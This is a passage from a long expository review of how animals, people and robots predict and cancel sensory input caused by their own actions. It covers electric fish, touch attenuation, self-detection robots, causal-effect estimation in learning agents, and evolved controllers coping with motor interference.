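$$p_k \leftarrow p_k - \eta\,(s_k + p_k),$$

where $\eta$ is a small learning rate. Starting from $p_k = 0$, the remaining response after $n$ pulses is $s_k(1-\eta)^n$. With $\eta = 0.001$, about 8% remains after 2,500 pulses and less than 1% after 5,000. If the pulses then stop, $s_k$ becomes zero and the neuron responds with $p_k \approx -s_k$, which is the negative image. Nothing in the rule identifies the pulse as the fish's own. The rule cancels any input that regularly arrives at the same time after a command.

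In *Internally Generated Predictions Enhance Neural and Behavioral Detection of Sensory Stimuli* (2018), Enikolopov, Abbott and Sawtell tested whether the negative image helps the fish detect prey. They delivered a weak electrical signal like that of a small invertebrate, together with artificial copies of the fish's pulse. They then scored how well the firing of individual cells revealed the signal, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection.

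One receptor's nerve fibre scored 0.53. When Enikolopov and colleagues used a computer to subtract the fibre's average response to the pulse, the score rose to 0.72, so the pulse had been masking information about prey carried by the fibre. A neuron in the electrosensory lobe scored 0.84 without this subtraction and only 0.87 with it, so the brain had apparently done most of the subtraction already.

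They then gave the same neurons identical pulses either just after a command, when the negative image could cancel the pulses, or independently of any command. In tests on 48 neurons, detection of prey-like signals was better just after a command. Negative images also helped the fish themselves detect these signals, and interfering with the learning process made both the neurons and the fish worse at detection. This is strong evidence for prediction and subtraction, because the experiments show both the prediction and that detection gets worse without it.

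A paralysed fish held in place is a simple case, however. Wallach and Sawtell (2022), in *An Internal Model of Sensorimotor Context in Freely Swimming Electric Fish*, recorded from fish for 30 to 134 hours as they swam in a tank. When a fish bends its tail, it moves its electric organ and changes the field at its skin. A given bend strengthened the signal at a patch of skin when the wall was on one side of the fish, but weakened it when the wall was elsewhere. If a bend adds 2 units in one place and removes 2 in another, the best prediction from the bend alone is zero, so subtracting it removes none of the bend's effect.

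In Wallach and Sawtell's computer model of the circuit, predictions from motor signals alone cancelled self-caused input poorly. Adding the position of the wall made cancellation almost perfect, and so did adding signals from receptors elsewhere on the body, from which the circuit could estimate that position. Recordings from the swimming fish showed similar cancellation. The input to the electrosensory lobe varied strongly with tail movements, but the neurons that probably carry its output hardly responded to them, wherever the fish was. These neurons still responded to a brass pole, though only when it was near a particular part of the body.

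Predictions also have to still work when behaviour changes. The fish vary how often they discharge, and *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe* reports that cancellation learned at one discharge rate also works at others.

The fish's own pulse also changes. It lengthens with age and rising testosterone, and it differs between species, so the timing of the efference copy has to change too. Biologists at Washington University in St. Louis recorded from every stage of the pathway in individual fish, according to the university's *New research reveals how brains update their predictions* (2026). For all three kinds of change, the timing first shifted in the same small group of neurons. Signals from there go on to the pathways for communication and for sensing objects, so one adjustment can correct the timing in both.

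### Why one's own touch feels weaker

In people, researchers usually measure how strong a touch feels. Garner and Egbert describe the force-matching task, in which a device presses on a participant's finger and the participant then tries to reproduce the force. Participants press either with their other hand, as if directly on the finger, or through a mechanism such as a lever off to one side. Healthy people consistently press too hard when they use the direct method, so a force they produce this way apparently feels weaker than the same force from outside, an effect called *sensory attenuation*.

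In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues had pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers, each trying to match the force they had just felt. The force rose by about 38% per turn, which would take 1 newton to 5 newtons in five turns. If a self-produced force of 1.38 newtons feels like an external force of 1 newton, and the brain predicts the force correctly, then the brain subtracts only about 28% of its prediction, whereas the electric fish's neurons subtract nearly all of theirs.

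The tickling experiments show that the prediction is specific to the timing and direction of the touch. Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999), in *Spatio-Temporal Prediction Modulates the Perception of Self-Produced Stimuli*, had participants move a robotic arm with one hand while a second arm stroked the palm of the other hand. The stroke tickled less than one the robot made by itself. When the robot delayed the stroke by up to 200 milliseconds or changed its direction relative to the participant's movement, it tickled more than it did without these changes. Participants were still moving in those conditions, so movement alone can't explain why their own strokes felt weaker.

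*Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive* tested whether people predict a touch they cause or discount it only after deciding that it was their own. Participants tapped with a right finger above a left finger, while a device delivered the tap that the left finger would normally feel. On some trials, the right finger unexpectedly met nothing. The tap on the left finger still felt weaker, so the brain must have made its prediction before it could learn that the contact had failed. The article also cites a brain-imaging experiment in which a self-produced touch on the left hand caused less activity than an external one in the secondary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Activity also fell in part of the cerebellum, which several models propose as the source of the prediction.

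An agent can predict a touch without subtracting it. Cancellation theories hold that the brain suppresses expected sensations, which makes unexpected ones easier to notice. Bayesian theories hold that the brain combines sensory input with its expectations and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. If the brain expects a force of 2 newtons and the finger signals 2 newtons, full subtraction leaves 0, while the Bayesian estimate is 2. In the Bayesian account, expectation makes perception more accurate, and it isn't obvious why the touch should feel weaker.

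Press, Kok and Yon (2020) tried to reconcile the two theories in *The Perceptual Prediction Paradox*. On their "opposing process" theory, perception initially favours what the brain expects, and a later process boosts events that turn out to be surprising. Each theory could then be right about a different moment. Testing this would require measuring perception at several times after an action, rather than taking a single rating of how strong a touch felt.

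Touches are generally harder to detect on a moving limb, whoever causes them. Researchers had often treated this effect, called *gating*, as the same thing as sensory attenuation. Kilteni and Ehrsson (2022), in *Predictive Attenuation of Touch and Tactile Gating Are Distinct Perceptual Phenomena*, measured both in one experiment. Movement made people less precise in judging both self-produced and external touches, but only self-produced touches felt clearly weaker. The two effects didn't interact, and people who showed more of one didn't tend to show more of the other.

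An experiment that compares touch during movement with touch at rest may be measuring gating, so it can't show that the brain predicts and subtracts. The tickling experiment avoids this problem because the participants were moving throughout. I think the human evidence for prediction is good and the evidence for subtraction is weaker. Pezzulo and colleagues write in their 2026 review that the signal lets the brain "attenuate or cancel" predictable input, which leaves open whether the brain subtracts it.

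### Robots and simulations that predict their own input

Engineers can use the same scheme without settling what people's brains do. As an example from robotics, Garner and Egbert cite Schillaci and colleagues (2016), who had a humanoid robot move, record the sound, and learn a forward model that predicts its motor noise from its movements. The robot can then subtract the predicted noise from what its microphones pick up. The training recordings have to contain mostly the robot's own noise, or the model will learn other sounds too. The controllers that evolved in Garner and Egbert's simulated robot handled interference in other ways.

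A forward model can learn more than a robot's own effects. *Using Efference Copy and a Forward Internal Model for Adaptive Biped Walking* (Schröder-Schetelig, Manoonpong and Wörgötter, 2010) describes a small physical robot with two legs and an accelerometer, which measures gravity as well as the jolts of walking. The forward model used the robot's motor signals to predict the accelerometer signal of normal walking on level ground. The robot then used the difference between predicted and actual readings to adjust its posture and gait on slopes.

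The robot doesn't cause gravity, but on level ground gravity's contribution to the reading repeats with every step, so the forward model learns it along with the jolts. On a 5-degree slope, gravity adds about 9.81 × sin 5° ≈ 0.86 metres per second squared along the direction of travel, which the model doesn't predict. The robot can therefore detect from the remainder that the ground isn't level. This is the information it needs, but only because the designers chose level ground as the baseline. If the robot had learned on a 5-degree slope, it would have treated level ground as the disturbance.

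Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) simulated the force-matching task in *Active Inference, Sensory Attenuation and Illusions*. According to the theory of active inference, the brain predicts the sensations a movement would produce, and reflexes then move the body to match. But at the start of a movement, sensory evidence indicates that the arm is still. If the brain gives that evidence full weight, it will correct its prediction and the arm won't move. Brown and colleagues proposed that the brain temporarily gives less weight to sensory evidence, and that touches feel weaker as a result.

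Brown and colleagues simulated an agent that could press on itself or receive an external force. One sensor registered only the force the agent produced, and another registered the sum of both forces. They measured the force the agent inferred and how certain it was. They assumed that people report a cautious estimate, near the lower end of the range they consider likely. Suppose the agent correctly estimates a 2-newton force both at rest and while pressing, with a standard deviation of 0.2 newtons at rest and 0.5 while pressing. If it reports a value 1.645 standard deviations below its estimate, it reports about 1.67 newtons for the external force and 1.18 for its own. To make its own force feel equal to the external one, it would have to press with about 2.5 newtons.

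The simulated agent pressed too hard, as people do. But Brown and colleagues built in both the rule that reduces the weight of sensory evidence during movement and the assumption about cautious reports. The simulation shows that these are enough to produce the illusion, but not that people's brains work this way. Kilteni and Ehrsson's results also count against this explanation, since reduced certainty during movement should make external touches feel weaker too.

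The simulation also suggests how the mechanism could go wrong. When the agent kept giving full weight to its senses, it had trouble moving. Making its predictions more confident restored movement, but the agent then attributed some of its own force to an external cause. Vallortigara traces a similar idea to the psychiatrist Irwin Feinberg, who suggested that a faulty efference copy could lead people with schizophrenia to hear their own inner speech as someone else's voice.

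Idei, Ohata and colleagues (2022) asked whether attenuation could develop without a rule that ties it to movement. In *Emergence of Sensory Attenuation Based Upon the Free-Energy Principle*, they trained a simulated neural network with separate areas for different senses and a higher area connecting them. It learned from two kinds of experience, one in which its own movements caused the external sensations and one in which something else did. They then measured how strongly its sensory areas responded to prediction errors.

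The responses became weaker when the sensations were self-produced and stronger when they weren't, and the higher area switched the network between the two states. Idei and colleagues didn't program that switch, but they chose the network's structure, trained it to minimise a particular measure of prediction error, and gave it separate examples of self-produced and externally produced sensations. An animal or robot in the world doesn't get these separate examples.

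## How can an agent learn which effects are its own?

An agent can learn from experience which effects are its own, as long as it sometimes acts in ways that don't depend on what else is happening. Researchers have built agents that learn this from the timing of movements, by comparing what happens when they act with what happens when they do nothing, or by matching a body's posture to its shape on camera. These agents mostly succeeded in their designers' tests, but they differ in which effects they treat as their own.

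An agent's own effects are hard to learn because it senses them mixed with effects from other causes. Suppose a robot stands on a slowly rotating platform that shifts its view 1 degree to the right every second, and turning left shifts the view another 2 degrees. If the robot trains a forward model on what it sees whenever it turns left, the model will predict a shift of 3 degrees. Subtracting this prediction from what the robot sees leaves nothing, so the robot attributes the platform's effect to its own turning. In the same way, the two-legged robot that learned to walk on level ground included the effects of gravity in its forward model.

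Designers can avoid the problem by training the robot where only its own movements affect its sensors, but such places are hard to find. Wilkins and Stathis also point out that the designers have then separated the robot's own effects from outside ones for it.

### Movements that start a second after the command

The psychologist John Watson proposed that infants pick out their own bodies by timing. On his account, three-month-olds treat an event as their own if it follows a motor command after a particular short delay, and as part of the environment otherwise. In *Self-detection in robots*, Stoytchev (2011) tested this idea on a physical robot that watched six coloured markers on its arm through a fixed camera.

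The robot first had to estimate the delay between giving a command and seeing itself move. It gave 500 commands in about 45 minutes, moving its shoulder, elbow and wrist to random positions, which roboticists call *motor babbling*. Each time a marker started to move, the robot measured the time since its last command and added it to a histogram. It then discarded every bar less than half as tall as the tallest and averaged the delays in the remaining bars.

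When the arm was the only thing moving, two recordings gave delays of 1.029 and 1.045 seconds. The delay was long because the arm's controller was slow. Stoytchev then used video editing to add a second arm that moved independently. The second arm's movements were spread almost evenly across the histogram because they had nothing to do with the first arm's commands, and the estimate was again 1.029 seconds. Markers on the wall seemed to move when the arm partly covered them, but they barely changed the estimate, which was 1.036 seconds.

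The procedure failed when the second arm copied the first with a fixed delay of two-thirds of a second. The histogram then had two peaks, at about 1.0 and 1.7 seconds, and the robot settled on a delay of 1.36 seconds, which matched neither arm. Stoytchev left the procedure unchanged, partly because animals rewarded at several different delays also learn the average. He also argues that no animal meets a perfect mimic for 45 minutes. That seems right for animals, but a factory robot might well stand next to an identical machine that repeats its movements.

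Once the robot knows its delay, it can label each marker "self" or "other". It counts a movement as matching if it starts within 25% of the usual delay, which means between 0.78 and 1.29 seconds after a command. It then calculates two scores for each marker:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{matching movements}}{\text{commands}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{matching movements}}{\text{all movements of the marker}}.$$

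A marker is "self" if both scores are above 0.75. The robot needs both because each can be high by accident. A curtain that flutters all day will often start to move about a second after a command, so its necessity is high, but its sufficiency is low because most of its flutters come at other times. A door that moves only once in the session, by chance a second after a command, has perfect sufficiency and almost no necessity.

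At first, the robot's own shoulder markers scored too low on necessity. The robot has seven kinds of command, one for each combination of its three joints, and the shoulder markers move in response to only four, which limited their necessity to roughly 4/7, or 0.57. Stoytchev fixed this by calculating necessity separately for each kind of command and using the highest value.

With that correction, the robot classified every marker correctly in all four conditions. When the second arm moved independently, the robot's own markers had sufficiency scores of 0.91 or more, while the other arm's scored 0.10 to 0.12. The lower scores are about what coincidence would produce, since the matching window covers roughly half a second of the five or so seconds between commands. The robot also rejected the mimicking arm, but only because Stoytchev gave it the right delay of 1.035 seconds instead of the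 1.36 seconds it had estimated in that condition.

In a final test, a television showed live video of the robot's arm from a second camera. The robot classified five of the six markers on the screen as its own when it ignored periods in which a marker was off the screen. It missed the sixth because the marker's colour on the television was too close to the wall's.

Timing is a simple cue, and the robot used it reliably, although it saw only a few brightly coloured markers and its delay hardly varied. The robot learned which things belong to it, but not how much of a change it caused. If wind blew the arm further than the motors moved it, the robot would still classify the markers as "self" and couldn't estimate how much of the movement the wind caused.

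### Doing nothing as a baseline

Wilkins and Stathis set out to estimate that share. Their idea is that when an agent does nothing, every change it senses must come from elsewhere. They define the self-caused effect of an action as

$$\delta(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}[X'(a) \mid X = x] - \mathbb{E}[X'(\varnothing) \mid X = x].$$

Here $x$ is what the agent observes now, and $X'(a)$ is what it would observe next if it took action $a$. The *null action*, $\varnothing$, is doing nothing, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything the agent can't foresee. On the rotating platform, the view shifts 3 degrees when the robot turns and 1 degree when it doesn't, so the effect of turning is 2 degrees.

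Medical researchers use the same formula to estimate the effect of a treatment, comparing patients' health with and without it. Like a patient who is either treated or not, the agent either acts or does nothing at any moment, so it observes only one outcome and has to estimate the other.

Wilkins and Stathis give an example in which an agent tries to move one step forward into a space that may be occupied. It observes its position and whether the space ahead is free. If the space is free, moving adds 1 to its position and doing nothing adds 0, so the effect is 1. If the space is occupied, its position stays the same either way, so the effect is 0. Whether the next space will be free is random, and the agent can't influence it, so its effect on that part of the observation is always 0.

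The effect therefore depends on the agent's current observation, so the formula includes $x$. If the space is free 70% of the time, the average effect of trying to move is 0.7 steps, but the agent never moves 0.7 steps. For this reason, Wilkins and Stathis consider the average close to useless in most environments.

To learn these effects, the agent trains a neural network $f(x, a)$ that predicts how its observation will change. Each round of training goes as follows:

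1. The agent takes an action $a$ and records the actual change, $x' - x$.
2. The network predicts the change for the null action, $f(x, \varnothing)$. This is the estimate of the external effect.
3. The network predicts the change for the action the agent took, and the agent subtracts the external effect from it. The result, $f(x, a) - f(x, \varnothing)$, is the estimate of the self-caused effect.
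4. The agent adds the two estimates together, compares the sum with the actual change, and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

In step 4, the two $f(x, \varnothing)$ terms cancel, so the sum is just $f(x, a)$. The network therefore learns to predict the total change, as an ordinary forward model would. To separate its own effects from other changes, the agent also uses the network to predict what would have happened if it had done nothing. That prediction is only as good as the agent's experience of doing nothing in similar situations. For example, an agent that has never kept still near a busy road can only guess what would happen if it did.

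Unlike von Holst and Mittelstaedt's scheme, the network also predicts outside events, so any input it fails to predict is an error that more training should reduce.

### Three tests

Wilkins and Stathis tried the method in three simulated environments. In Cartpole, a standard test problem, a pole stands on a cart and the agent can push the cart left or right or apply no force. The network separated the effect of each push from the effect of gravity on the pole.

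The second environment was Freeway, an Atari game in which the agent is a chicken crossing a road. The agent sees only images, and it can move forwards or backwards or stay put. The network was not given labels showing which pixels were the chicken, but after training it limited self-caused effects to the pixels around the chicken and placed the passing cars among the external effects.

The third was based on experiments in which researchers held an ape on a rotating platform and found neurons that distinguish the ape's own head movements from those the platform imposes. The simulated ape could turn its view left or right in a scene with moving cubes while its platform rotated at random. This is hard because both kinds of rotation change the image in much the same way. If the ape turns 5 degrees left while the platform carries it 5 degrees right, the view doesn't change. The network still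 estimated the two opposing effects separately, with some help from the platform's colour, which indicated which way it would turn next.

Wilkins and Stathis present these results as graphs and images of the estimated effects, which look close to the true effects. Their main article doesn't give error rates, so it's hard to say how precise the estimates are or to compare them with another method's.

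### When the comparison goes wrong

The comparison works only if outside influences are the same, on average, whether or not the agent acts. Wilkins and Stathis call this assumption *parallel trends*, a term from statistics. It clearly holds in Freeway, because the cars move the same way whatever the chicken does.

An agent can estimate an action's effect by subtracting the average change when it doesn't act from the average change when it does. This fails if the agent decides when to act based on something that isn't in its current observation. Suppose a sailor observes only the boat's position. Gusts push the boat 3 metres a minute, and rowing moves it 2 metres a minute. The sailor remembers whether it has been windy and rows only in calm weather. The boat then moves 2 metres a minute when the sailor rows and 3 when the sailor rests, so the estimated effect is −1 metre a minute, as if rowing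 moved the boat backwards. If the sailor instead tosses a coin to decide whether to row, and it is gusty half the time, the boat averages 3.5 metres a minute with rowing and 1.5 without, and the difference is the correct 2 metres a minute.

Wilkins and Stathis rule this out by assuming that the agent acts only on what it currently observes, which they admit may not be realistic for animals. Random action is safer, and this is why Stoytchev's robot moved its arm at random. If the arm had moved only when something else in the room did, those other movements would have been counted in the histogram too.

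The formula also covers only the next observation. In Cartpole, a push changes the cart's speed immediately but its position only from the following step. If a push raises the speed from 0 to 0.2 metres per second and each step lasts 0.02 seconds, the cart moves 4 millimetres in the next step. The cart would move those 4 millimetres even if the agent did nothing in that step, so the formula counts them as external. The same happens at every step, so the formula never attributes the cart's movement to the agent, even though the cart moves largely because the agent pushed it.

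The formula correctly measures the immediate effect of the latest action, but it's a poor guide to everything the agent has caused. It would do even worse with Stoytchev's arm, which started moving about 31 video frames after each command. If every frame counted as a step, the formula would classify all the arm's movements as external.

Wilkins and Stathis suggest comparing longer sequences, though they leave this for future work. For example, the agent could compare one push followed by nine steps of doing nothing with ten steps of doing nothing. If we ignore the pole, the cart ends up 36 millimetres further on in the first case, and all of that counts as the effect of the push. However, a longer comparison needs predictions further into the future, which are usually less accurate.

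Some bodies also have no obvious way of doing nothing. Wilkins and Stathis suggest using the action that takes the least energy as the null action, and many video games have a built-in "no input" option. For a drone hovering in still air, however, the null action could be either switching off the motors or applying the thrust needed to hover. With the motors off, the drone would fall about 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second, so if that is the null action, hovering has a self-caused effect of 5 centimetres upwards. If hovering is the null action, it has no effect, and switching off the motors has an effect of 5 centimetres downwards. Both descriptions are consistent, and the designer decides which one the drone learns.

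Corcoll and Vicente, who also study how agents can learn the effects of their actions, object that doing nothing still has an effect. Wilkins and Stathis reply that what happens when the agent does nothing belongs to the environment by definition. I think this answers the objection for a chicken at the side of a road, because nobody would call the passing cars an effect of its standing still. It's less convincing for the drone, because letting go of the controls is something the drone does.

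Researchers have also studied the simpler question of where an agent's effects are. Watson introduced the term *contingency awareness* in 1966, in his work on infants, for noticing which parts of one's experience depend on one's own actions. In 2012, Bellemare, Veness and Bowling applied the idea to Atari games, calling the parts of the screen that the agent's action affects "contingent regions". Later agents learned to find these regions by, for instance, working out which action produced a given change in the image. According to Wilkins and Stathis, such methods can identify the region but don't measure how much of the change in it the agent caused.

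### Matching a posture to a picture

A robot among other robots has a more basic problem, working out which of the bodies it can see is its own. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot with 29 joints learn this from its posture. The robot knows the angle of each joint and which way it is facing, which is a robot's version of *proprioception*, the sense of one's own body position. A fixed camera in front of the robot shows it two bodies, standard image software extracts the outline of each, and the robot has to pick its own.

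Nobody tells the robot which outline is right, even during training. Instead, Chen and colleagues use the fact that the robot's current posture must match one of the two outlines in the current image, but probably matches neither in an image from another time. They train one network to turn postures into lists of numbers and another to do the same for outlines, so that similar lists indicate a match. The networks score well if each posture is closer to the image from the same moment than to 31 images from other moments.

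Within each image, the outline that better matches the posture gets more weight. The networks gradually learn to favour the robot's outline because doing so helps them pick the right image. Favouring the other body's outline doesn't help in the long run, because that body moves independently of the robot.

The trained robot picked the right outline 99.69% of the time in real images that also contained a person. It may have done this just by choosing the outline shaped like a robot, so a simulation with two identical robots was a better test, and there it was right 99.50% of the time. Chen and colleagues also gave the joint angles and the scene to four general-purpose AI models that handle both images and text. On the identical robots, the best of these was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

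Giving both outlines equal weight during training reduced accuracy to 75% with a person and 96% with an identical robot. So it seems to matter that the networks can settle on one of the two bodies while they are still learning.

Unlike Stoytchev's robot, this one doesn't need a characteristic delay, and it can identify itself from a single image while standing still. But it could not tell itself apart from another robot in the same pose. Chen and colleagues paired the simulated robots' poses at random, so matching poses would have been rare. A robot that closely copied the first would be a much harder test. Every image also contained exactly two bodies, and the camera stood nearly 2 metres away, so the robot had an outside view of itself that an animal gets only from a mirror.

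The robot then used the outlines it had chosen to learn a three-dimensional model that predicts where its body will be for any set of joint angles. To test how much the model depends on correct choices, Chen and colleagues deliberately swapped some of the outlines and measured how well the predicted body overlapped with the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.90 with the robot's own choices, as good as with perfect labels. It fell to 0.87 when 90% of the outlines were correct, 0.72 at 70% and 0.11 at 50%. The robot then used its body model to reach a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts.

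### What an agent can predict from its own plans

Picking up a tool extends what an agent can control. A person holding a hammer, for example, can move the hammer's head almost as directly as their own fist. *Ego-Foresight* (Nunes, Dehban and colleagues, 2024) introduces a learning method that can count such tools as part of the agent, because it counts anything the agent can predict from its planned actions.

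The method takes a few video frames and the agent's next actions and predicts a later frame. It describes the frames with two sets of features. The larger set describes the whole scene, and the method copies it forward unchanged. The method updates the much smaller set step by step using the planned actions. Because the small set can hold little information, the network predicts best when it uses that set for the changes that are easiest to predict from the actions, usually the movements of the agent's own body.

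In one simulated task, a robot arm picks up a hammer. The network predicted that the hammer would move with the arm, because once the arm holds it, the arm's movements determine where it goes. In another task, the arm opens a door, and the network predicted that the door would stay almost still. Nunes and colleagues explain that the door's movement wasn't consistently related to the arm's from one attempt to the next.

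When the robot's arm pulls the door, Wilkins and Stathis's formula counts the door's movement as the robot's effect, because the door would have stayed shut if the robot had done nothing. Ego-Foresight instead leaves the door in the background, because the robot can't predict the door's movement well from its own actions alone. The formula is suited to learning what an agent can change, and Ego-Foresight to learning what it directly controls.

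Nunes and colleagues added Ego-Foresight to two existing methods for learning by trial and error from images. It improved DrQ-v2 on 21 of 26 simulated tasks and made it worse on none, and it improved TD-MPC2 on 8 of 10. The DrQ-v2 version also scored better overall than a rival method that gets an exact outline of the robot from the simulator. The gap was larger in tasks that involve tools, which suggests that including the tool along with the robot helps.

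Nunes and colleagues also had to start training with a period of random movement, called motor babbling. When the agent pursued its goal from the outset, its movements weren't varied enough for it to learn what each action looks like. Too much babbling delayed learning the task. Enlarging the small set of features also made results worse, possibly because the network could then predict things other than the agent.

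### Detecting an effect and recording it

An agent can behave as if it knows its own effects without representing itself as their cause. Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots*, discuss experiments in which infants learn that moving a limb connected to a mobile makes the mobile move. A simulated "babybot" also came to move the connected limb more often, although nothing in it represented its own causal role. So moving the connected limb more often isn't enough to show that an infant knows it is moving the mobile.

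Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, studied this difference in a small recurrent neural network. The network receives four wavy, slightly noisy signals and predicts their next values. Its action adds to the first signal and leaves the other three alone. Ye trains two predictors, of which only one knows the action, and defines *agency gain* as

$$\mathcal{A} = \text{Err}_{\text{world}} - \text{Err}_{\text{self}},$$

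where $\text{Err}_{\text{world}}$ is the squared error of the predictor that doesn't know the action and $\text{Err}_{\text{self}}$ is that of the one that does. Suppose the action shifts the signal by +2 or −2 at random. Without knowing the action, the best guess is no shift, and the squared error is 4. A predictor that knows the action makes almost no error, so the gain is about 4.

If the action is always +2, however, both predictors learn to expect the shift and the gain is zero. Agency gain therefore measures how much variation in the agent's actions matters. Comparing the action with doing nothing would still give an effect of 2, provided the agent had sometimes done nothing. When Ye used two training schemes that directly pushed the network towards actions that would make the predictors disagree, the network settled on an almost constant action and the gain vanished. Another scheme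 tried out four possible actions and chose the one on which the predictors disagreed most. This kept the action varied, and knowing the action then removed about 84% of the prediction error.

Ye also tested whether a simple readout of the network's internal state could detect that the network had acted within the last 50 steps. The readout detected only 12.3% of such moments, even after training meant to make the network store this information. When Ye gave the network an extra input, a fading record of the strength of its recent actions, the figure rose to 56.5%.

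Ye concludes that a network can use its own actions to predict what happens next without keeping an explicit record of having acted, and the evidence for this part of the result is good. The improvement with the extra input is less surprising, because that input is itself a fading record of the network's actions. About 8% of the record remains after 50 steps without action, so the input alone could usually be enough to tell whether the network had acted recently.

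In another experiment, Ye trained networks to encode whether they were acting at that moment. In one network, the action depended on the network's own state, and in the other, Ye replaced the action with random noise that had the same statistics. Both initially encoded the answer with over 90% accuracy. After Ye removed the training signal and ran them for another 5,000 steps, accuracy stayed at 94.9% in the first network but fell to 53.9%, close to guessing, in the second. Ye argues that the information lasts only if it helps the network predict. Ye did not repeat this experiment with several random starting points, so the gap might be smaller in other runs.

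Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, asked whether an agent's knowledge of its own effects changes what it does later. Han's main agent uses simulated neurons that communicate in brief spikes, as biological neurons do. One of its actions is pleasant at first but harms it after a delay. The agent makes a lasting change to its behaviour only after an event that matters and that the agent both owns and caused. Han multiplies the scores for these conditions, so an event that scores zero on any of them causes no lasting change.

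After learning, the agent avoided the harmful action in 96% of runs. Han then erased its memory of individual events, and it still avoided the action in 92% of runs. Without the agent's copy of its own commands, the avoidance rate fell to 4%.

Han compared two versions of a simpler agent based on Ye's method. One used self-caused events to make lasting changes, and the other only detected them. Their agency gains were almost identical, at 0.828 and 0.825. After Han erased their memories, the first version always avoided the harm and the second never did. In a harder task with 24-dimensional observations, the first avoided it 74% of the time and the second still never did, while random choice would avoid it 20% of the time.

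The experiment's design partly guaranteed the difference between the two versions, because Han had switched off the second version's only mechanism for lasting learning. In a more informative experiment, agents learned eight tasks in a row while outside events produced misleading coincidences. Agents that multiplied the scores ended with 88% accuracy across the tasks. When Han averaged the scores instead, an event the agent hadn't caused could still get two-thirds of the full credit, and accuracy on the old tasks fell to chance.

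## What did simulated robots evolve to do when their motors disturbed their sensors?

They changed how they moved. In Garner and Egbert's simulations, a small robot has to find a lamp and stay near it while its motors feed interference into its light sensors. One robot ran a motor slowly enough to avoid most of the interference. Another produced strong interference mainly while it was already detecting the lamp. When the interference came in waves, the robot made the waves fast and the light signal slow, so its network could pick out the light. None of the evolved controllers that Garner and Egbert analysed predicted the interference and subtracted it, as the electric fish does with its own pulse.

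### The task

Before any interference, each of the robot's two light sensors reads

$$s = \frac{5\,\max(\cos\phi,\,0)}{1 + D^2},$$

where $D$ is its distance from the lamp and $\phi$ is the angle between the lamp and the direction the sensor faces. A lamp straight in front of the sensor gives a reading of 0.5 from 3 units away and 4 from half a unit away. Because of the way the sensors point, together they miss only a wedge about 60 degrees wide directly behind the robot, and the evolved robots make good use of this blind wedge.

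Each motor interferes only with the sensor on its own side. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the controller receives the average of the light reading and the interference. The interference never exceeds 1. At the start of a trial, the lamp is 3 units away, so the interference can be twice as strong as the light. Right next to the lamp, the light can be five times as strong as the interference. The task is therefore hardest while the robot is approaching the lamp.

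As a formula, the score that the genetic algorithm uses is

$$F = \frac{\sum_t t\,d_t^2}{\sum_t t},$$

where $d_t$ is the distance at time $t$ and a lower score is better. A robot that never leaves its starting point scores 9. If it could spend the first half of the trial at the lamp and the second half back at its starting distance, it would score 6.75. In the opposite order, it would score 2.25.

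The four lamp positions in each generation are all 3 units from the robot's starting point and at right angles to one another. They change from one generation to the next, so a controller cannot do well by following one fixed route. Trials last 10 or 20 units of time.

Garner and Egbert first evolved a population without interference. They used it as the starting point for each population with interference, so that they could compare every robot with its ancestor.

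### Why subtraction should have worked

The interference adds to the light, so a controller that predicts it correctly can subtract it. Garner and Egbert designed the network to be able to make this prediction. The two neurons that drive the motors connect back to the six in the middle of the network, which gives those six the information they need to predict the interference. The interference is a smooth function of motor activity, and a CTRNN with enough neurons can approximate any smooth dynamics.

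A robot that subtracts should also score better than one that slows down to keep its motors quiet, because it can keep its ancestor's speed, but this advantage is fairly small. The robot's speed is the sum of its two motor activities, so it can't exceed 2 units of distance per unit of time. Lower scores are better, and in a 10-unit trial a robot that drove straight to the lamp and stopped there would score about 0.03 at full speed and about 0.14 at half speed. The algorithm only checks which of two controllers has the lower score, so even this difference counts, but a controller that subtracts inaccurately could easily lose more than it gains from speed.

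Subtracting the interference is also harder than it sounds, because the right amount to subtract depends on the light as well as on the motor. The mixed reading is multiplied by 5 and goes into an input neuron, which squashes it to between 0 and 1 before the rest of the network receives it. If the input neuron has a bias of 0, interference at full strength raises its output from 0.50 to 0.92 in the dark, but only from 0.993 to 0.999 when the sensor faces a lamp about 1.2 units away. In principle, a network can still calculate the light level exactly, because for any given motor activity each output corresponds to a single light level. But the approximation result guarantees only that some network is large enough to do this, and six neurons may not be enough.

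### Reversing until the light appears

Without interference, the fittest robot reliably got close to the lamp in tests at twelve positions, numbered like the hours on a clock face with 12 straight ahead. It then stayed close for far longer than the trials had lasted. Garner and Egbert describe how it does this as a simple program:

1. Reverse towards the lamp, so as to pass it on the right.
2. When the lamp suddenly appears to the right sensor, switch to driving forwards while turning gently left.
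3. When the lamp has dropped out of the sensor's view behind the robot, go back to step 1.

Reversing makes the light easy to detect. If the robot drove forwards to the lamp, the reading would climb gradually from a low value. When it reverses, the lamp stays in the blind wedge until the robot is almost beside it, and then the right sensor's reading jumps from zero to a high value. The robot responds by driving forwards, which puts the lamp behind it again and ends the signal.

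The robot turns by a different amount when it reverses than when it drives forwards, so each back-and-forth cycle leaves it facing a new direction and it gradually moves around the lamp. For example, with its left motor at −0.8 and its right at −0.7, it reverses at a speed of 1.5 and turns about 1.4 degrees per unit of time. With the left motor at 0.1 and the right at 0.8, it drives forwards at 0.9 and turns about 10 degrees per unit of time.

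The left sensor plays no part in this orbit. When the lamp started on the robot's right, switching off the left sensor for the whole trial didn't change the robot's path. The left sensor matters for some other starting positions. With the lamp directly behind it, the robot first reversed, and then the left sensor detected the lamp from about time 2 to time 8. During this period the robot drove forwards and turned hard left until only the right sensor could detect the lamp. It then followed the usual program.

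### Keeping a motor quiet

The first kind of interference switches on when a motor runs faster than half speed:

$$\psi(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-50(|m| - 0.5)}}.$$

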